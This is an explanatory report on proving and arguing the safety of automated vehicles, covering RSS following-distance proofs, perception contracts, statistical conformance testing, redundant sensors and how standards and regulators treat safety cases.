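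$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 and 8 m/s², this gives

$$d_{\min}=10+0.25+55.125-25=40.375\text{ m}$$

The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it reacts and 55.125 metres while braking from 21 m/s. The front car needs 25 metres to stop.

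RSS requires the rear car to respond whenever the gap falls below $d_{\min}$. It must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder once the response time is over, and if it comes to a stop, it must not move off until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction over time:

1. At the start, the gap is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe, there is no collision, because two cars cannot touch without first being too close.
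3. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the worst case, so the required response prevents a collision.
4. The response ends when the gap is safe again or when the car has stopped and is waiting for a safe gap. The argument then starts again from step 1.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) proved this rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They let both cars choose any acceleration within the limits, so the proof covers every planner that follows the rule, including one that contains a network. Their printed formula for $d_{\min}$ lacks the factor $\rho^2$ in its second term. With a response time of two seconds, the printed distance would be three metres too short in this example, and the cars could collide. KeYmaera X could not have proved that version for all response times,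 so the error is probably only in the text. The prover can catch this sort of mistake because the definition of "collision" does not depend on the formula.

The theorem holds only within the chosen limits. If the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², the proof no longer applies. Raising this limit makes such cases rarer but lengthens the required gap. With no limit, the rear car would have to stay 65 metres back, the same gap it would need behind a stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits.

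"Safe" also has a special meaning in RSS. A car that follows the rules does not cause a crash, but it can still be in one. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. A proof that a planner follows RSS therefore does not establish a crash rate, and a safety case that needs one must include an estimate of how often other people break the rules.

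### When the measured gap is wrong

Now suppose the actual gap is 36 metres but the perception component reports 41. The planner compares 41 with 40.375 and continues as before. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car starts its worst-case response at that moment, the rear car needs 4.375 metres more than it has and hits the stationary car at about 6 m/s.

The theorem is still true. One of its premises is that the car responds whenever the real gap is unsafe, but the car responded to the reported gap. The argument is valid but unsound because that premise was false, and neither a second proof of the theorem nor a better prover would have prevented the crash.

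An error in measured speed has a similar effect. If the front car is travelling at 18 m/s but the system measures 20 m/s, the required gap is actually 45.1 metres, so a gap of 41 metres would be too short even if the system measured it perfectly.

The size of a perception error is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If the minimum safe gap is between 36 and 41 metres, reporting 41 metres for a gap of 36 is dangerous, while reporting 66 for a gap of 60 is a larger error but harmless. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a test built on this idea. Engineers use RSS to compute which actions are safe in the world as the car perceived it, and which are safe according to a more accurate reference. A perception error is dangerous if it makes an action appear safe that is unsafe according to the reference. This test is far more relevant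 to a safety case than intersection over union, but it depends on correct reference measurements.

The minimum distance also depends on the road surface. If the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² because its side of the road is wet, $d_{\min}$ rises to 95.5 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that few people would buy a car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill. It proposes dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into narrow regions, each with its own limits and its own proof. The car may still pick the wrong region, for example by mistaking black ice for wet asphalt, and the proof would then assume more grip than the road provides.

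Strauss and Mitsch use their proof to derive monitors that check during the drive whether the proof still applies. A monitor tests whether the model allows the change between two successive measurements. If the front car loses 1 m/s in a tenth of a second, it is braking at 10 m/s², and the monitor reports that the assumed limit of 8 m/s² no longer holds. The monitor would also detect a sudden five-metre jump in the reported gap, but not a gap that was always reported as five metres too long, because the reported motion would still obey the laws of physics.

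### Perception contracts

Engineers usually connect two separately checked components with an assume-guarantee contract. Each component guarantees a property as long as its assumptions hold, and one component's guarantee serves as the other's assumption. For a planner, the natural assumption is a limit on perception errors, but according to *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), studies of learned driving policies usually assume ideal perception instead.

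A perception contract makes the limit explicit. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) contains an early form of the idea, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give a general definition. For every true state $x$ of the vehicle, the contract $M(x)$ is the set of outputs that the perception component may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

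- Conformance: in every state $x$ and environment $e$ that the contract covers, the component's output $h(x,e)$ lies in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: if the controller receives any outputs that $M$ allows, the vehicle stays safe.

Together, the two conditions imply that the real vehicle stays safe, provided the contract covers every state the vehicle can reach. Correctness involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion, so engineers can often prove it. Conformance is a claim about the network, but a much weaker one than "the network recognises everything correctly", and nobody has to specify which pixels make up a car.

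For the following-distance rule, a contract could allow the reported gap $r$ to exceed the true gap $g$ by at most 10%. The planner would treat a gap as safe only if

$$r\ge 1.1\,d_{\min}$$

which is 44.4 metres in the example. Since $r\le1.1g$, it follows that $g\ge d_{\min}$, so correctness takes one line to prove if the speeds are known exactly. The report of 41 metres for a gap of 36 breaks this contract, because it is almost 14% too high. The contract does not forbid reports that are too low, so a network that always reported a gap of zero would conform, and the car would never drive. A useful contract needs a lower limit too.

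A contract can also allow for missed frames. At ten frames a second, five missed frames in a row delay the response by half a second. Raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 1 second covers this delay and lengthens the required gap from 40.4 to 56.5 metres. The designers can therefore calculate how much longer the gap must be for a given number of missed frames, and choose between a longer gap and a better network.

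### Testing whether the network keeps the contract

Proving conformance would require a formula for every image the camera could record, so developers usually test it. Li and colleagues sample states and environments, count the share $\hat p$ of outputs that meet the contract, and use a standard inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true share $p$ satisfies

$$p\ge\hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

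About 15,000 samples bring the last term down to one percentage point at 95% confidence. If every sample conforms, the exact calculation reaches the same conclusion with only 299, so the inequality requires far more samples than necessary when errors are rare.

It also applies only to a contract fixed before the sampling. The algorithm in the paper fits the contract to the same samples it counts, which makes the result look better than it is. Counting fresh samples instead would solve this.

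The larger gap is that the theorem assumes all outputs conform, while the claim about the network is that 99% do. At ten frames a second, a 1% failure rate means a violation every ten seconds on average. Most would be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after one. To complete the safety argument, developers need either a limit on violations over a whole drive or a controller that tolerates occasional violations.

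In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use recorded drives to derive error bounds that will hold throughout a new drive with a chosen probability. They then compute every position the vehicle could reach under those bounds and check that none is unsafe. Bounding the error separately at each time step would require far more data. For 95% confidence over 100 steps, each step would need 99.95% confidence, which takes at least 1,999 recorded drives, whereas a single bound for the whole drive can need as few as 19.

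Geng and colleagues' main idea is that perception errors depend on where the vehicle is and how it is moving. Lidar beams, for instance, reflect badly at certain angles. They set separate error bounds for separate regions, so that large errors in one region don't loosen the bounds everywhere else. They tested this on a simple benchmark, in which a car has to get up a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale race car with lidar. In both cases, the set of reachable positions was much smaller than with bounds that depended only on time. The guarantee is still a probability, and it assumes that new drives resemble the recorded ones.

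Li and colleagues use contracts to find the conditions under which a system is safe. Their algorithm starts with a wide range of conditions and, if it cannot prove safety for all of them, narrows the range until it has either a proof or a counterexample. They applied it to an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2,300 metres from the runway, and to a drone that flies through gates. Low sun was one of the dangerous conditions for the aircraft. A carmaker could use such a result to exclude low sun from the ODD, and would then need a guard that recognises when the sun is low.

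### Correcting errors during the drive

On the road, the car does not know its true state, so it cannot check whether an output meets the contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore turn the contract around. Given an output $y$, they look for all the states that could have produced it:

$$M^{-1}(y)=\{x\mid y\in M(x)\}$$

The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. With the 10% contract, a reported gap of 41 metres could come from a true gap as small as 37.3 metres, so the controller would assume 37.3 metres and start to respond.

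The team tested this in simulation on a cruise control system with one network that detects vehicles and another that detects lanes, in varying weather and on different roads. The correction made 33 of 45 scenarios safe in which the original system had violated a safety requirement, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to the contract, because the set they computed did not always contain the true state.

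That is a good result for such a mild intervention, but it does not prove safety. The team trained another network to estimate the sets from data rather than deriving them from a verified contract, so the corrector also depends on learned behaviour. The original system had failed in all 45 scenarios, so they are a fair test of the correction but cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

Missed objects are harder to correct than wrong distances. If the network sometimes overlooks a stationary car at any distance, there could be a car directly in front of the bumper even when the output is "nothing ahead", so the only safe response is to stop. If developers can show that the network never overlooks a car within 30 metres, the riskiest state is a stationary car 30 metres ahead. With the limits from the example, the RSS formula then allows a speed of 12.7 m/s, or about 46 km/h. A weaker claim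 about the network still supports a proof of safety, but only at a lower speed.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Carmakers can also ask less of each network by using several. Suppose two channels each miss an obstacle with probability $10^{-4}$, and the car brakes if either detects it. If the misses are independent, both channels fail with probability $10^{-8}$. If 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, the joint probability is about

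$$0.01\times10^{-4}=10^{-6}$$

which is a hundred times higher. Making each channel ten times better without changing that 1% would improve the joint figure only tenfold.

Two channels that share no defect can still fail together more often than independence would predict, because both may perform worse in the same conditions. If fog makes up 1% of driving, and each channel misses 1% of obstacles in fog and none in clear air, then each has an overall miss rate of $10^{-4}$. If their failures were independent across all driving, both would miss an obstacle with probability $10^{-8}$. The actual probability is $0.01\times0.01^2=10^{-6}$, even if their misses in fog are independent of each other.

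A system with two sensors can still lack redundancy. SMIRK brakes only if its radar and its network both respond, so the second sensor reduces ghost braking but increases the number of missed pedestrians.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a compromise, a majority vote among three subsystems with different technology. They assume that two subsystems fail together at most $c$ times as often as they would if they were independent. If each has a probability of at most $p$ per hour of missing a danger, and the same for reporting a false one, the vote goes wrong with a probability of at most

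$$6\,c\,p^2$$

For a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour and $c=1$, each subsystem needs a $p$ of about $1.3\times10^{-5}$. Demonstrating that takes roughly 230,000 hours of recorded driving without an error, instead of billions of hours for the complete system.

The saving disappears if $c$ is not a small constant. Suppose 1% of each subsystem's misses affect all three. The vote then misses dangers at a rate of at least $0.01p$, so $p$ can be at most $10^{-7}$, and the demonstration takes 30 million hours. In this case $c$ is at least 100,000.

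### What evidence is there of independence?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their case for a small $c$ on how the sensors work. Radar copes well with bad weather but can mistake irrelevant metal objects for obstacles, while a camera has the opposite strengths. They expect fog to make the camera miss objects and the lidar report false ones. This reasoning is physically plausible, but they did not measure how often the subsystems fail together.

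The physical argument for independence also applies only to the sensors. If developers trained the networks that interpret all three signals on recordings of the same streets, labelled by the same people, the networks may share gaps unrelated to fog or metal. The argument does not apply at all to two camera networks trained on similar images. If SMIRK's team had trained a second anomaly detector on the same three figures, it might well have rejected the construction worker too.

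The Adelard templates illustrate how shared failures limit the benefit of redundant sensors. If five independent sensors each find 90% of objects, a majority of them finds 99.1%. If half of each sensor's misses concern the same objects, however, the majority cannot find more than 95%. According to the templates, sensors may consistently fail on an object that is absent from the training data. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends that engineers not assume independence and base estimates of correlation on experiments where possible.

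In principle, developers can measure how often two channels miss the same objects by collecting objects that one channel missed and counting how many the other missed as well. If the second channel found all of 299 such objects, they could be 95% confident that it shares less than 1% of the first channel's misses. But at a miss rate of $10^{-4}$, collecting 299 misses takes about three million independent objects. Supporting a joint miss rate of $10^{-8}$ would take around 30,000 misses, none of them shared, and so about 300 million objects. Using different sensors, suppliers and training data makes independence more plausible but does not quantify it.

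### What a monitor has to sense

The RSS proof about the planner covers every combination of speeds and every way of braking within the limits, which no road test could do. When the developers retrain or replace the detector, they have to test conformance again, but the proof still holds as long as the contract stays the same. The contract also specifies which errors to count.

The remaining premise is about perception, and the monitor depends on it as much as the planner does. An RSS monitor needs the gap between the cars and the speed of each, and these must come from a source other than the planner's network. If the same network supplies both and overestimates the gap by five metres, the monitor and the planner will use the same wrong value, and the monitor will give no protection against the error.

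Radar is a good candidate for a monitor that detects a car ahead, since it measures distance and speed directly and conventional software can process the signal. The monitor has an easier task than the main network because it only has to detect whether something solid is in the way. But it may make the car brake for a harmless metal object, and braking hard at speed is dangerous when another car is close behind.

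Pedestrians are harder to handle. Under RSS, the right response to a person at the roadside depends on whether they are on a pavement or at a crossing, and on who has priority. A monitor must also account for people it cannot see, such as a child behind a parked car, so it has to recognise which parts of the scene are hidden. Conventional software cannot reliably extract all this from a camera image.

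Because perception is difficult without AI, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the guard may contain AI too, as long as it differs from the main system. This departs from the templates' rule that guards contain no machine learning, and it again raises the possibility that the guard and the main system could fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby call for research into AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor", but the guard was supposed to remove the need to demonstrate a network's reliability.

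If all sensors fail, the templates suggest an "eyes closed" strategy of slowing down and stopping. From 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s², the car drives blind for five seconds and 50 metres. It also has to detect that its sensors have failed. A camera that has stopped sending images is easy to detect, but a network that overlooks a pedestrian produces the same output as it does on an empty road.

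## What standards and regulators accept as a safety argument

Several of the main standards and laws on automated driving require a structured safety argument made of claims and evidence, and none requires the argument to be a formal proof. A developer may write parts of it in logic, but no rule gives the argument more weight because a computer has checked it.

### Standards for developers

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions in road vehicles, requires a safety case. MISRA, a British group that writes guidance for car software, published guidelines in 2019 that covered only the argument ISO 26262 requires. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) continues that work for self-driving cars.

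ISO 26262 ranks formal methods for verifying code, but not for the safety argument itself. Part 6 of the 2018 edition grades methods of verifying software at four levels of risk, from A to D. At levels C and D it recommends formal verification but highly recommends inspection by people. A proof that SMIRK's brake manager meets its specification would therefore count as evidence under the standard.

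Tables of this kind are poorly suited to learned components. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) examined the standards for industrial machinery, which similarly require developers to choose more measures from a list as the risk rises. The standards do not specify how effective a measure against software faults has to be, so nobody can tell whether a new measure for networks is as good as an old one for code. The strictest level allows a safety function to fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, while networks for common classification tasks are wrong once in 10 to 1,000 inputs. This comparison is rough, because a pedestrian appears in many frames and one wrong frame need not stop the car from braking.

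Adler and Klaes have another objection that doesn't depend on these numbers. An auditor can check that every document a standard demands exists, but the reason those documents together show that the system is safe stays unstated. That did little harm while safety functions were simple. For systems that have to interpret a complex scene, Adler and Klaes want developers to state that reason in an assurance case.

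ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers cases where a detector works as built but fails to detect a person. The 2019 version was meant for driver assistance and included a warning that higher levels of automation might need further measures, while the 2022 edition covers all levels. Developers look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown scenarios is acceptable. For unknown scenarios, they can only argue inductively, from how long and how widely they have searched.

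Locherer and colleagues point out that two newer documents, ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles and the American standard UL 4600 for autonomous products, require an assurance argument. ISO/PAS 8800 outlines such an argument in an annex and calls for evidence about the component's requirements, data, training, testing and behaviour after release. UL 4600 consists largely of lists of topics that a safety case must address, including how developers collected the training data and how the network handles unusual inputs. It sets no minimum performance level for a detector. An argument written in ordinary English can satisfy both documents.

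Developers can also keep testing a claim after release. Locherer and colleagues describe safety performance indicators, which attach a measurable limit to a claim. For a person detector, the limit might be five missed detections in a row. They say that violating the limit violates the argument's validity. In formal logic, the argument would still be valid, but one of its premises would be false.

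ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance for systems that do all the driving under set conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. It describes a layered safety case for the whole driving system. According to the scope in BSI's *Safety for automated driving systems*, the guidance exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published.

### What EU law means by unreasonable risk

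In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for vehicles that drive themselves within a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Manufacturers must describe their operational design domain (ODD), acceptance criteria, choice of scenarios and test methods, and must state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The regulation includes missed and false detections among the hazards, so it covers perception.

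Risk is unreasonable, under this regulation, if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The claim to establish is therefore

$$R_{\text{automated}}\le R_{\text{manual}}$$

within the ODD. This is precise enough to serve as the conclusion of a proof, but it is also permissive. Suppose manually driven shuttles injure ten people over a certain distance, one of them a road worker. Automated shuttles injure four people over the same distance, three of them road workers. Overall risk has fallen by 60%, while the risk to road workers has tripled, and the inequality still holds. SMIRK's anomaly detector, which mostly rejected the construction worker, is an example of how a network could produce such a pattern. The scenario tests might reveal it, provided somebody thought of including road workers.

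The regulation gives an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. It would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show that a system meets this limit, so manufacturers also have to rely on simulation and analysis.

The EU has so far limited registrations of automated vehicles to 1,500 per vehicle type per year, according to a recital reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. The Commission lifted the limit for automated valet parking in March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

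The EU's AI Act currently adds little for cars. It leaves AI safety components in vehicles to the vehicle rules, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Until then, the Act's duties on risk management, data and documentation do not apply directly to a pedestrian detector, and neither does the procedure that Locherer and colleagues describe for machinery. In that procedure, an assessor can get access to the data and the model and may call for retraining.

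### The UN regulation

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two parallel texts. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries with different approval systems, including the United States, and each country decides how to bring it into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

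Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on tests with a pass mark (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers have to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, the draft global regulation set no numerical performance limits and mandated no particular technology.

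NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, lists "submission of a valid Safety Case" among the draft regulation's requirements. Here "valid" more likely means acceptable than logically valid, and software could check only logical validity.

Some of the draft's performance requirements would be hard to put into a formula. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this forbids even one collision caused by the system. The safety case, however, only has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, which leaves room for some collisions. Formalising both requirements would mean deciding how they fit together and what "cause" means. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) offers one definition of "cause", under which a car that follows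 its rules never causes a collision. The system must also detect objects "relevant" to the driving task, and a formula would need to specify when a pedestrian on the pavement is relevant.

A guidance document will help approval authorities apply the text. The version of November 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers evidence and the structure of the safety case. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would make clear that the document's examples are not compulsory and that each safety case needs assessing on its own merits. A manufacturer could then submit an argument in either formal logic or prose.

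China has based its mandatory standard on the global text and added more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than manual driving in general, which includes tired and drunk drivers. The Act leaves the details of the evidence to later regulations, and the government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), by the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, proposed that developers send the regulator a safety case report with a structured argument for why the evidence is complete enough. The consultancy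 preferred this to fixed rules because it would allow different methods of assurance.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, and there is no federal standard specifically for automated driving. According to Sidley, federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. The rule on automatic emergency braking fits this requirement well, because a car in a track test either hits the mannequin or doesn't. Safety cases are a poor fit because competent reviewers can disagree about them. A proof checker would give every reviewer the same result, but they would still disagree about the premises.

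For now, the US regulator is working on voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases among the guidance's possible chapters, and the public can comment on these until July 2027.

The states decide whether automated vehicles may operate. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, compared ten jurisdictions and found three main approaches. Georgia and North Carolina require little more than registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington add a plan for dealing with the police, a self-certification and reports after deployment. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia also require a permit. The requirements used to sort the states do not include a safety argument, although individual permits may involve more documents.

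### Who reviews the argument and what they see

Under ISO 26262, the reviewer of a high-risk function must be independent of the department that developed it, but can work for the same company. For EU type approval, the reviewer is a public authority or a technical service, an organisation that tests and inspects on the authority's behalf. The draft UN rules let authorities demand audits, demonstrations and further tests. In the US, no federal official has to approve the argument before the car goes on sale.

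None of this guarantees that a reviewer sees the network. The EU application form has an entry for an outline of the software architecture, such as a block diagram, but its section on the safety concept has no entry for the trained parameters or the training images. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers keep confidential material on their own premises as long as inspectors can examine it there.

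The most useful kind of access depends on the evidence. To find gaps such as the one in SMIRK's training images, a reviewer needs the data rather than the parameters. Running the network on new images would be even more useful. But repeating a robustness proof requires the parameters, so a manufacturer that relies on such proofs gives reviewers a reason to ask for them. Repeating the proof about following distance requires only the rule and its limits.

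### Safety cases that companies publish

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, published the framework of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora divides these into many subclaims, written in English. In Graydon's terms, the argument is formal only in that it has a fixed structure. No proof checker could accept the step from the five claims to the top one without an added premise that the five together make the vehicles acceptably safe.

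*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, builds its safety case. The argument covers hazards from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service, and a separate assessment examines how credible the argument and the evidence are. The paper does not include the complete case or a proof that a computer could check.

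Neither company has published the full evidence behind its claims. Outsiders can look for a missing subclaim, but they cannot judge whether the detector finds enough pedestrians. In Rushby's terms, they can examine the logic doubt but not most of the epistemic doubt. Translating Aurora's framework into symbols would not change that. Outsiders can examine both kinds of doubt for SMIRK, because its makers also released the evidence.

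### A good crash record and a closed road

Once driverless cars are in service, their operator also has their crash record as evidence. For example, a fleet of driverless taxis might have covered 300 million miles with 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Suppose several of these taxis drive into a closed construction zone on a freeway. Nobody is hurt, but the regulator bars the fleet from freeways, while its cars still carry passengers on city streets.

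The crash record is strong evidence for a claim about averages, which is the kind of claim the EU's definition of unreasonable risk requires. It reflects how people and cars behaved in real traffic, so it doesn't depend on assuming that test images resemble the road. But it covers only the roads the fleet used, in the proportions it used them, and it probably combines many versions of the software. It also provides little evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so only three or four would be expected over this distance. A manufacturer has no such record when it first applies for approval.

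The freeway incident concerns a different claim, that the cars respect road closures. If the operator's safety case includes the premise that they always do, a single car in a closed lane makes that premise false, however good the average is. If the premise is that they almost always do, several cars entering the same closure are still worrying, because they probably failed for the same reason. The incident alone does not show whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and planned badly, and the remedy depends on which. Barring the fleet from freeways narrows the ODD and stops the immediate danger, but it does not answer that question.

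The two pieces of evidence are compatible, because a fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still be unfit for one kind of road. A safety case would need the crash record to support its claim about overall risk. Before the cars return to the freeway, it would also need a separate argument about closures.

### Should regulators require formal arguments?

Supporters of machine-checkable arguments expect them to make review stricter. An assessor reading hundreds of pages can easily miss a mismatch like the one between SMIRK's requirements and its test report. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a validator that public bodies or accredited reviewers could use to check whether a submitted case is complete and consistent, and a registry in which overseers could trace changes between versions. Automated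 help may be welcome because there may be too few qualified assessors for AI-based safety components, according to a warning cited by Locherer and colleagues.

Updates are the other reason. Chen and colleagues observe that engineers increasingly consider hand-built safety cases insufficient for systems that change quickly. Adler and Klaes describe a modular alternative, the Digital Dependability Identity, which links a formalised assurance case to the system's architecture and hazard analysis. Each supplier states what its component guarantees and under which assumptions. For example, the supplier of an infrared camera might assume that workers' clothing lets through enough heat for the camera to detect them. If the carmaker or the supplier changes something, software can list the claims that depend on it.

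This would make updates cheaper, though perhaps not by much. Software can quickly find the claims that a retrained detector affects, but developers still have to retest the detector, which is usually the expensive part. The saving would be greatest for updates that don't change the network.

Opponents worry that some readers cannot follow a safety argument written in formal logic. Graydon's concern about people who never learned formal logic extends to judges, police officers and people injured in a crash, who cannot challenge an argument they cannot read.

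A certificate from a proof checker could also make weak premises look better supported than they are. PVS accepted the argument about enlarged bounding boxes although no real detector can meet its premise E1, so the argument would have satisfied a regulator's requirement for a machine-checked proof. Developers under pressure to pass would have an incentive to assume whatever the proof needs. Nobody has tested this prediction about how people would behave, or the prediction that a formal requirement would make reviewers more careful.

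A formal requirement would also favour cars with a separate perception component, whose output engineers can describe in a contract, over cars with end-to-end models. Siddartha Khastgir calls the UN rules' approach "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Some regulators might welcome a push towards designs that people can check, but they would have to defend it as a policy in its own right.

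Much of the benefit does not depend on deduction. If manufacturers had to submit their claims, numerical limits, software versions and links to evidence in a common machine-readable format, software could find contradictory limits and outdated test results even if the steps between claims remained inductive. The claims could stay in English. This requirement would be more modest than requiring a formal proof and, on present evidence, easier to justify. Manufacturers could still add proofs where they have something precise to prove, such as a rule for following distance.

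GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. Before then, approval authorities could run the kind of comparison Graydon sketched, using their own reviewers and safety cases with known mistakes.
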